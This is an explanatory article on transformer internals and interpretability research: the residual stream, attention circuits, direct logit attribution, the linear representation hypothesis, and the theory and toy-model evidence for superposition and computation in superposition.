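# Superposition and Induction Circuits in Transformers

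## What passes between the layers of a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. ChatGPT and Claude both run on transformers. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the numerical weights, and nobody writes down what the weights are for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes as it produces its output.

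In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads that copies from earlier text. Both ideas concern the vectors that pass from layer to layer, so it helps to know what those vectors are before judging either idea.

### One sentence through four layers

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023), Janiak, Rager and colleagues gave the unfinished sentence "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" to GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer that Neel Nanda trained on web text and Python code. The model's most probable next word was "bottom", with "top" second.

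A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly common words and pieces of rarer ones. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, $W_E$, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. In GELU-4L each vector has m = 512 numbers. The model then adds a second vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. At this point the vector for the last "the" differs from the vectors for the two earlier ones only in its position part, and it contains no information about cupboards or the choice between top and bottom.

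That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later component adds its output. Each layer adds to it twice. The attention heads go first and bring in information from other positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows, and works on each position by itself:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant vectors, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The outputs of $\sigma$ are the activations of the MLP's neurons. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, or 2,048 for a stream of this width.

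After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the cupboard sentence, the logit of "bottom" was 1.07 higher than that of "top", so the model made "bottom" about 2.9 times as probable ($e^{1.07}$).

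Without its layers, a transformer reduces to $W_U W_E$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a model can at best reproduce how often each token follows the current one. It would make the same prediction after every "the". The information that makes "bottom" a good guess has to reach the last position from earlier ones, and only attention heads move information between positions.

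### Where a head reads and what it writes

At position t, an attention head computes a query from the stream vector $x_t$ and compares it with a key from each position s up to and including t. The comparison gives the attention pattern:

$$A_{t,s} = \text{softmax}_s\left(\frac{x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\right)$$

$A_{t,s}$ is the weight that position t gives to position s, and the weights from each position add up to 1. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ project the 512 numbers of the stream down to the head's smaller space of $d_{head}$ dimensions, often 64 or 128. The formula follows *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Elhage and colleagues leave out the square root, which only rescales the scores.

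The head then collects a value from each position, in proportion to these weights, and projects the result back up to the width of the stream:

$$\text{out}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

The two formulas have no weights in common. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form what Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads from. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes at the destination. In a one-layer model, multiplying each circuit out through the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table with a row and a column for every token. The QK table gives the score between any two tokens, and the OV table gives the effect of reading one token on the logit of every other. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so computing a table is not enough to understand it.

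An example with invented numbers shows how independent the two parts are. Suppose that at the last "the" of the cupboard sentence, a head gives "top" a score of 3 and two other tokens a score of 0, with the remaining tokens ignored. The softmax weights are then about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the head writes mostly $W_O W_V x_{top}$. With one set of OV weights, this vector raises the logit of "top", which is plain copying. Reversing the sign of those weights makes the vector lower that logit instead, which would be more useful in this sentence, but leaves the attention pattern unchanged.

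This division causes errors in trained models. In a one-layer model, a single head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more probable must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more probable. This is because the QK circuit depends only on "keep" and the current word, and the OV circuit only on "keep" and the next word. Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in the weights of their models.

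The division also makes heads easier to analyze, because the softmax is the only nonlinear step in a head and lies wholly on the QK side. If a researcher records the attention patterns in one run and holds them fixed in a second, the head's output is a linear function of its input. No similar method works for MLPs, because their nonlinearity sits between the two matrices. This is one reason Elhage and colleagues got much further with attention heads than with neurons.

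### A sum that nothing overwrites

Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and their outputs simply add. Write $a_k$ for the total that the heads of layer k contribute at some position, and $p_k$ for the output of that layer's MLP. After layer $\ell$, the stream at that position is

$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + p_k)$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding. No component has any means of erasing the stream. It can only add. A vector that a head writes in the first layer is still there in the last, exactly as written, unless some later component happens to add its negative.

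Elhage and colleagues suspected that some heads and neurons erase information from the stream to free up room. Janiak and colleagues measured a case in GELU-4L. They used the projection ratio, $a \cdot b / \|b\|^2$, which gives the share of a head's output b that is present in a stream vector a. They followed L0H2, head 2 of layer 0 (counting from zero), over 300 samples of the training data. The ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of L0H2's output in the median case.

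To test whether what those six heads wrote depended on L0H2's output, the researchers subtracted that output from the vectors that the heads took their values from. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91, so most of the cancelling depended on the heads reading L0H2's output.

This matters for a popular shortcut called direct logit attribution. Since the final stream vector is a sum, the logits are also a sum (up to a scale factor), and multiplying a single component's output by $W_U$ shows which words it favours. On the cupboard sentence, the method attributes to L0H2 a clear push towards "bottom" over "top". But the push stayed the same when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, so the head cannot have been using the cupboard. The layer-2 heads then cancel, on average, about 61% of what the method attributes to L0H2. The study covers one head in one small model, so the 91% and 61%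 figures may not be typical. In any such sum, though, the size of one term means little if a later term cancels it.

The formula above also omits layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean and rescales the result before each component reads the stream. Elhage and colleagues show that neighbouring weights can absorb everything in this step except the rescaling, which multiplies the whole vector by a factor that varies from input to input. The stream can still be described as a sum, but comparisons between paths through different layers become less exact.

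The residual stream also has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that read from it and write to it. In a 50-layer model with the usual four neurons per stream dimension in each layer, the layers before the midpoint have 100 neurons for every stream dimension, and the layers after it have another 100. This is a reason to suspect superposition in the stream, but not proof of it.

Some recent models have given up the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report on that series of models, describes a design in which several residual streams run side by side. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied the DeepSeek-V4-Flash version, which has four. If the rows of X are the four streams and F is an attention or MLP block, the update is

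$$X_{l+1} = H^{res}_l X_l + (H^{post}_l)^\top F(H^{pre}_l X_l)$$

The learned weights $H^{pre}$ set the mix of streams that the block reads, $H^{post}$ distributes its output across the four streams, and $H^{res}$ mixes the streams with one another. If $H^{res}$ is set to the identity, each stream is again a running sum. When Zhao and colleagues made this change in layers 22 to 42, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 1.9%, but the same change in layers 0 to 21 raised it by 41%. So the running-sum description roughly holds in the later half of this model, while in the earlier half information also moves between streams without any head or MLP writing it there. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a larger departure, in which each block reads a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of their fixed sum. Most interpretability methods assume a single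 stream and, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes, do not carry over directly to multi-stream models.

### Features, directions and neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, for example that the text is in French. On the simplest account each feature has a direction in activation space and a strength. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature i and $f_i$ its strength on the present input, the activation vector h, with its m numbers, is approximately

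$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, w_i$$

where n is the number of features. When the directions are at right angles and have length 1, the dot product of h with $w_i$ gives back $f_i$ exactly.

A neuron is one axis of the space inside an MLP. Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, there is some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, because rotating the stream along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would not change the model's outputs. There is therefore no similar reason to expect a single dimension of the stream to stand for a feature.

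Even inside MLPs, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. This does not prove superposition, which depends on the angles between feature directions rather than on how those directions line up with the neuron axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features that lie along the axes of two neurons. Rotating both directions by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so a dot product still recovers each feature's strength without error.

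All of this assumes that features are directions, an unproven idea called the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form holds that every feature is a direction, and the weak form that some are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) collects evidence on both. Sentiment, the difference between male and female words (such as "king" and "queen") and the latitude of places all have good linear representations in at least some models. But the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral in several other models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding version of the strong form "almost certainly false", and the counterexamples support that judgment. The weak form has plenty of support but is very hard to refute, because a success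 with one feature in one model implies nothing about other features or models.

Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell "my piece" from "your piece" in its activations with 99% accuracy, but could tell black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Researchers who claim that a feature is linear need to name the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data. They should also separate the assumption that a layer stores features by adding them up as directions from the further assumption that a linear map can read them back, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) does.

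### What a result can show

Those Othello classifiers were probes. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from the activations at one site (a layer, token position and component). In an ablation, a researcher removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average or its value on another input, to see what changes. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see which outputs change to match the first run.

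These methods support claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues set out a scale of six levels:

| Level | Claim about a feature | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | The activations carry some information about it | Some decoder beats a guess that ignores the activations |
| L2, accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can read it accurately | The decoder's error is below a stated limit |
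| L3, identification | This is its direction | The method recovers the direction itself, up to sign and scale |
| L4, substitution | A reconstruction can stand in for the activations | The model behaves the same after the swap |
| L5, causal use | The model uses it | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route |
| L6, faithful mechanism | This is how the computation works | The account predicts the results of interventions that played no part in building it |

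Meeting a higher level does not always mean meeting the lower ones, and the common mistakes come from treating evidence for one level as evidence for another. A probe that detects French with high accuracy establishes L2 only for that type of decoder. It does not show that the probe's weights are the direction along which the model stores French, or that any later layer uses it. A poor score does not show that the information is absent, because a linear probe can fail where a nonlinear decoder succeeds. Substituting a reconstruction may leave every output unchanged, which satisfies L4, but still fail L6 because the reconstruction produces those outputs by a different computation.

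Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if it is causally relevant to the concept it stands for, so when they say they found a feature, they are making a claim at L5. Others use the word for anything a probe can read, and a reader who moves between the two usages can mistake an L2 result for a causal one.

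## Working out when a layer can store more features than it has dimensions

Nobody has a list of the true features of a trained language model, so it is hard to tell whether a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by inventing the features. They generated lists of random numbers, treated each number as a feature, and trained a tiny network to compress each list into fewer dimensions than it had numbers and then reconstruct it. Because they knew the features, they could tell from the weights whether and how the network stored each one.

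### A network with known features

An input f holds the values of n features. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses f to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W is the direction $w_i$ of feature i, and the network uses the same directions to write the features and to read them. Training minimises the average of

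$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature i, a weight that the researchers choose. Multiplying out the two steps shows where errors come from:

$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is the interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

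Without the ReLU, the network can do no better than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the m directions along which the data vary most. With 20 features of decreasing importance and m = 5, the linear version kept the five most important features however sparse the data were. The ReLU version did the same on dense data. On sparser data it represented more than five features in directions that were not all at right angles, beginning with the less important ones.

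Overlap by itself is a weak criterion, because anyone can draw twenty overlapping arrows in a plane. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore require two things of a set of features in superposition. The direction of each feature must overlap with that of at least one other in the set, and a single decoder must recover all of them to within a stated tolerance ε. They score recovery by

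$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\big]}{\text{Var}(f_i)}$$

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the feature's mean. If some linear decoder reaches 1 − ε, the feature is in linear superposition. If only nonlinear decoders do, it is in nonlinear superposition. Shi and colleagues work through two cases that are small enough to check by hand.

### Two features in one dimension

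Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be independent on-off features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. There is one dimension, and the features take opposite directions in it, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. The decoder outputs ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. With p = 0.05, the four possible inputs give:

| $f_1, f_2$ | Probability | h | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
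| 0, 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The decoder fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and h looks the same as for an empty input. The expected error is $2p^2$, or 0.005. Storing the first feature alone and always outputting 0 for the second costs p, or 0.05, which is ten times as much. Sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below 1/2. (A fairer rival would output the second feature's mean instead of 0. Its error is p(1 − p), which moves the break-even point down to 1/3.)

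Each feature has variance $p(1 - p)$ and expected error $p^2$, so $R^2 = 1 - p/(1-p)$, about 0.95 here. $R^2$ approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder does much worse. The best linear estimate of $f_1$ is p + h/2. At p = 0.05, this is 0.55 when only the first feature is active, 0.05 when h is zero and −0.45 when only the second is active. The estimate's $R^2$ is exactly 0.5 for every p, so a linear probe would score poorly on a feature that the next layer could read almost perfectly. Applying a threshold of 0.3 to these estimates would give the right answer except when both features are active, but a threshold is nonlinear.

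### Three features in two dimensions

Consider three features that can each take any non-negative value, assigned to three directions of length 1 in a plane. The directions are at 120° to one another, so every pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the three readings before the ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the output matches the features exactly for any t.

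When two features are active, each reduces the other's output by half its own strength. If both have strength 1, the three outputs are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If their strengths are 1 and 0.4, their outputs are 0.8 and 0, so the weaker feature is lost. If all three features are active at equal strength, their directions add up to zero, and h is the same as when no feature is active.

The errors with two active features come from the decoder. A decoder could subtract the smallest of the three readings from all of them and divide by 1.5, which turns 1/2, 1/2 and −1 into 1, 1 and 0. This recovers every input with at least one inactive feature. A ReLU can't do this because it acts on each reading separately, and this method requires comparing them. No decoder can reliably recover the input when all three features are active, because a different input produces the same h.

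How much this matters depends on how often features are active at the same time. If each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active on 13.5% of inputs, and two or more are active on 0.7%.

### Keeping, sharing or dropping a feature

The two-feature example also shows how importance enters. Give the first feature importance 1 and the second importance I. Keeping only the first costs Ip, keeping only the second costs p, and sharing costs $(1 + I)p^2$. Sharing is therefore cheapest when

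$$p < \frac{\min(1, I)}{1 + I}$$

When the two features are equally important, the limit is 1/2. If the second feature has importance 0.1, the limit falls to 1/11, and above it the second feature is dropped. If the second feature has importance 10, the limit is again 1/11, but above it only the second feature is stored. Rare features share a dimension because dropping a feature causes error every time it occurs, while sharing causes error only when both features occur together.

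Elhage and colleagues mapped the same choice by training ten models at each combination of two settings. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the share of inputs on which features were active from 1 down to 0.01. The resulting phase diagram has three regions with sharp borders, in which the second feature is absent, has the dimension to itself, or shares it with the first feature in the opposite direction. They also computed the loss of each arrangement directly and found that the loss curves cross, so the best arrangement changes abruptly at the border. Three features in two dimensions gave similar diagrams.

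In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a model without a bias. He found another region, at low sparsity with both features important, where the two weights are about equal at $1/\sqrt{2}$. The network then represents that a feature is active but not which one. He also found settings where the loss has two separate minima, so training can end in the worse one. Researchers who repeat these experiments need to train several models per setting and keep the one with the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues trained some five-neuron models a thousand times.

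The positions of the borders are specific to this network. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated the diagrams, reported that they look quite different with other activation functions. Scherlis and colleagues (2022) studied a version with a quadratic objective. Shi and colleagues report that in this version, whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred feature divided by the square of its variance. If the kurtosis is above 3, its value for a normal distribution, some features share dimensions. Otherwise, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. An on-off feature has a kurtosis above 3 if it is active on less than about 21% of inputs. This threshold differs from the one above, but in both models features tend to share dimensions when they are rare.

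### Fractions of a dimension

With many features of equal importance and sparsity, the directions form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained models with n = 400 and m = 30 and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2}$$

The sum includes feature i itself, so a feature at right angles to all others has $D_i = 1$. Later papers call this quantity feature capacity. For the triangle it is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. In the trained models the capacities gathered at a few values, each belonging to a known shape:

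| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The same shapes appear as solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons on a sphere would arrange themselves to be as far apart as possible. When only one feature is active, minimising the toy model's loss is nearly the same problem, because the loss penalises directions that are close together.

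A large model contains many such shapes at right angles to one another, so features interfere only within their own shape. For example, when five features share three dimensions, three of them form a triangle and the other two form an opposite pair along the remaining axis. Each feature in the triangle has a capacity of 2/3 of a dimension and each in the pair has 1/2, rather than all five having 3/5. The total is 3·(2/3) + 2·(1/2) = 3, the number of dimensions, which is the maximum possible. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) proves that whenever the total reaches this maximum, each feature lies within a single eigenspace of $WW^\top$, a subspace in which the matrix scales every vector by the same factor, and the features in each eigenspace spread evenly over it. In the five-feature example, the matrix scales the triangle's plane by 3/2 and the pair's axis by 2, and the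 capacities are the reciprocals of these numbers. This result explains the fractions but assumes that the layer has used all its capacity.

The shapes distort when features differ. Starting from a pentagon, Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer. The other four moved into its space, and once it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the model dropped the fifth feature. They thought the geometry was in some ways "too elegant to be true" and probably in part peculiar to their model. In the quadratic version, features tend to form one large block instead of many small shapes, which supports their caution. Capacity is also purely geometric, so a feature with capacity 1/2 may be easy or hard to read, depending on what else is active and on the decoder.

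### How much overlap is unavoidable

However training arranges the directions, there is a minimum to how much they overlap in total. Suppose all n directions have length 1, and collect their inner products in the matrix $G = W^\top W$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions live in m dimensions, and none is negative. The squares of m numbers that add up to n are smallest in total when the numbers are equal, which gives

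$$\sum_{i,j} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2 = \sum_e \lambda_e^2 \;\ge\; m\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{n^2}{m}$$

Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m}$$

For five features in two dimensions, the bound is 5·3/2 = 7.5. In a regular pentagon, each direction is 72° from two of the others and 144° from the other two. The squared cosines are 0.095 and 0.655, so each direction contributes 2·(0.095 + 0.655) = 1.5, and all five contribute 7.5. This equals the bound, so no arrangement of five unit vectors in the plane has a lower total.

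Dividing by the number of pairs gives the typical overlap. With m = 512, the width of GELU-4L's residual stream, and ten times as many features, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.042. With unlimited features, this minimum rises only to $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. Adding features barely increases the overlap required, so the number of features active at once matters much more than the number stored.

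The same algebra limits linear decoders. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance $\sigma^2$, reading each along its own direction gives a total expected error of at least $\sigma^2 n(n-m)/m$, which is $7.5\sigma^2$ for the pentagon. Multiplying every reading by $m/n$ reduces this to $(n-m)\sigma^2$, or $3\sigma^2$ for the pentagon, and Shi and colleagues show that no linear decoder does better. The average $R^2$ is therefore at most $m/n$, which gives the earlier limit of 0.5 for two features in one dimension.

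### Features that occur together

Real features are correlated, and correlation can raise this limit. In the simplest case, two features always have the same value f and share one dimension, both with direction $1/\sqrt{2}$. Then $h = \sqrt{2} f$, and reading along either direction returns exactly f. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from interference by the other feature. More generally, if n features vary in only m independent ways, a linear decoder can recover all of them from m dimensions.

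Prieto and colleagues tested how far this applies to text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of", and treated the presence of each word in a short stretch of text as an on-off feature. They trained the toy model on 1.6 million such stretches. With m = 1,000, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones. No month was at right angles to the others, but a linear decoder recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.98. "Christmas" lay close to "December", so the presence of one raised the reading of the other.

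Words connected with the Beatles show both kinds of interference in one model. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network barely reconstructed it. In real text, where the band members' surnames tend to appear nearby, the $R^2$ was above 0.5, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading of "Beatles".

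The dominant mechanism depends on the layer's width and on how much training penalises large weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a direction of length about 1 for each stored feature, so the squared weights sum to roughly n. A linear projection needs a sum of only m. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, therefore favours the arrangement that uses correlations, as does a very narrow layer. In one network with m = 800, Prieto and colleagues found the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and another 4,073 in nonlinear superposition, counting a word as recovered at a threshold of 0.5.

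Elhage and colleagues had already tested correlated features, and their results at first look different from those of Prieto and colleagues. Their networks placed features that occur together at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there was not. With even less room, a correlated pair merged into a single direction representing their sum, and the network could no longer distinguish the two features. Features that never occur together tended to take opposite directions. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the data. The features in the earlier experiments varied in too many independent ways for a few dimensions to cover, while the words in real text share a lot of structure.

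But a circle of features does not prove superposition. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated. The embeddings still contained a map of the country, and a linear probe could use them to locate cities it had not been trained on, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The network had stored two coordinates for each city, but a plot of a thousand cities looks like a thousand separate features arranged in a pattern.

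### How wide the layer must be

Shapes and average errors are little help in understanding a layer with a million features. If at most k of the layer's n features are active at once, the number of dimensions it needs depends on the decoder and on what the decoder has to guarantee.

Take the strictest case for a linear decoder. One fixed linear map must read every feature to within ε, for every possible choice of k active features with strengths between −1 and 1. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that about $k^2 \log n$ dimensions suffice, by choosing the directions at random. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, the interference in any reading is at most kμ, so it is enough to have μ = ε/k. When every entry of every direction is $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ at random, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $n^2/2$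 pairs, so some choice has no bad pair as soon as

$$m > \frac{4 \ln n}{\mu^2} = \frac{4k^2 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

An error below 1/2 is enough to tell an on-off feature's two values apart. With ε = 1/2 and k = 10, the formula gives about 22,000 dimensions for a million features. Raising n to a trillion only doubles that number, but raising k from 10 to 20 quadruples it.

The paper also proves a lower bound of about $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ on the number of dimensions, so a cleverer arrangement cannot do much better. The bound holds even if the map reads and writes along different directions. In outline, a matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank, so if the layer is too narrow, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes. With so many interfering pairs, some feature has at least 2k others interfering with it, and at least k of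 these push its reading in the same direction. An input that activates those k gives an error above ε. Adding a bias and an activation function to each reading does not change the bound by much. The ReLU helped a great deal in the two-feature example because the bad case was rare, but here the error must stay small for every input, including the rare bad ones.

The $k^2$ drops to $k$ if the guarantee need not cover every input. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) fixes the set of active features and shows that about $k \log n$ dimensions are enough for a linear decoder to recover them with high probability. Fewer dimensions are enough because interference terms with random signs partly cancel, so $k$ terms of size $\mu$ typically add up to about $\sqrt{k}\,\mu$ instead of $k\mu$. This setting is closer to that of a trained network,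 which does not receive inputs with every combination of features, though real features may not interfere with random signs.

A nonlinear decoder can combine the small width with the strict guarantee. Basis pursuit, a method from compressed sensing, searches all feature vectors that would produce the observed h and picks the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. With suitable directions, including random ones, it exactly recovers every input with k active features.

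| Decoder | Guarantee | Dimensions, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Error below ε on every input with k active features | $k^2 \log n$ |
| One linear map | Small error with high probability, for a fixed set of k active features | $k \log n$ |
| Sparse optimisation | Exact recovery of every input with k active features | $k \log(n/k)$ |

For k = 10 and a million features, $k^2 \ln n$ is about 1,400 and $k \ln(n/k)$ is about 115, leaving out the constants. But basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem for every input, while a single transformer layer has only one matrix multiplication and one simple nonlinearity to extract features from the previous layer's output. A feature may therefore be present in a layer, in the sense that some algorithm could extract it, even though the next layer cannot.

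These results let a narrow layer hold an enormous number of linearly readable features. They are compatible with the ceiling of m/n on the average $R^2$ of a linear decoder because $R^2$ measures error relative to each feature's variance. A feature that is on for one input in ten thousand has a variance of about 0.0001. A reading that is typically off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, a hundred times the variance, so its $R^2$ is far below zero even though the reading is accurate enough to tell whether the feature is on.

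The exponential numbers also hold only if k stays fixed as features are added. If each feature instead has a fixed probability of being active, k grows with n. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of features a layer can hold is then only proportional to m, with a factor that grows as the features become sparser.

The direction used to read each feature must overlap little with the directions used to write the others, but the feature directions themselves need not be nearly orthogonal. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives a construction that adds one long vector to every writing direction and a second long vector, almost at right angles to the first, to every reading direction. All the writing directions then point nearly the same way, and so do all the reading directions, but the readings remain accurate. This is impossible if the vectors must have length close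 to 1. So to tell from the angles between feature directions whether the features can be read accurately, one also needs to know the lengths of the vectors and the directions used to read them.

### Why computing costs more than storing

A transformer layer computes new features as well as carrying existing ones forward. The toy model does not test this computation because its only task is to return its input. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a network with ReLU neurons in its hidden layer to output the absolute value of each feature. Computing each absolute value separately takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 of the 100 features. On dense data each neuron responded to one feature, but on sparse data neurons responded to several, and the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

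The researchers traced one way the network did this. A neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B, and output weights of 1/2 and 2. When B is −1, the neuron's activation is 1/2, which gives the correct output of 1 for B and an error of 1/4 for A. When A is 1, the activation is 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for A but an error of 4 for B. A second neuron then pushes B's output below zero whenever A is active, and the final ReLU removes the negative value. So almost all the interference falls on B's output, where the network can cancel it.

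Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how such computation scales. In one of their tasks, the inputs are on-off features and the network must output the logical AND of each of n′ chosen pairs, in a specified order. For a fixed number of active features, merely storing the n′ outputs takes a number of dimensions proportional to log n′. Computing them requires the weights to specify which pair goes to which output. There are n′! possible orders, and choosing among them takes about n′ log n′ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, each with m × m weights of fixed precision, holds only about $m^2$ bits, so

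$$m \gtrsim \sqrt{n' \log n'}$$

For a million ANDs, this bound is around 4,500 neurons, while storing the answers takes about 20 dimensions (ignoring constants in both cases). Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the bound when at most two inputs are active, with a width of about $\sqrt{n'}\log n'$.

The bound applies to an architecture that can perform every version of the task, given the right weights, but Shi and colleagues stress that one particular function may need far less. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed that a single layer can make the ANDs of all pairs of n inputs readable at once, with a width that grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Each neuron in their construction connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both inputs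 in a pair gives a readout of their AND. This shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. It also means that a layer with random weights can contain every AND in readable form, so finding one with a probe is not evidence that the model learned to compute it.

### Do trained toy models compute in superposition?

Researchers have disagreed about whether networks learn to compute in superposition, and much of the argument concerns one small task. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It achieved a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50. They took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons, which they called compressed computation. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a related task with ANDs, objects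 that earlier toy models have hidden layers narrower than their inputs, which makes it hard to distinguish compressed computation from computation in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that the network's lower loss on the ReLU task depended on a linear mixture of the features that was not part of the intended computation. The network had a residual connection and a fixed random embedding whose directions overlapped slightly. According to Shi and colleagues, this combination made the task equivalent to fitting ReLU(f) + Mf, where the matrix M mixes the features linearly. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage over the simple network disappeared. Their curves come from single training runs without error bars, but the result undermines the original inference.

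The most recent work, *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), changes the loss function. It also removes the residual connection, and with it the mixing. The network again handled half of the features and dropped the rest when trained on squared error, but it handled all 100 when trained on the fourth power of the error. The fourth power favours many small errors over a few complete failures. An error of 1 on one feature adds 1 to either loss, while four errors of 0.5 add 1 in total to the squared loss but only 0.25 to the fourth-power loss.

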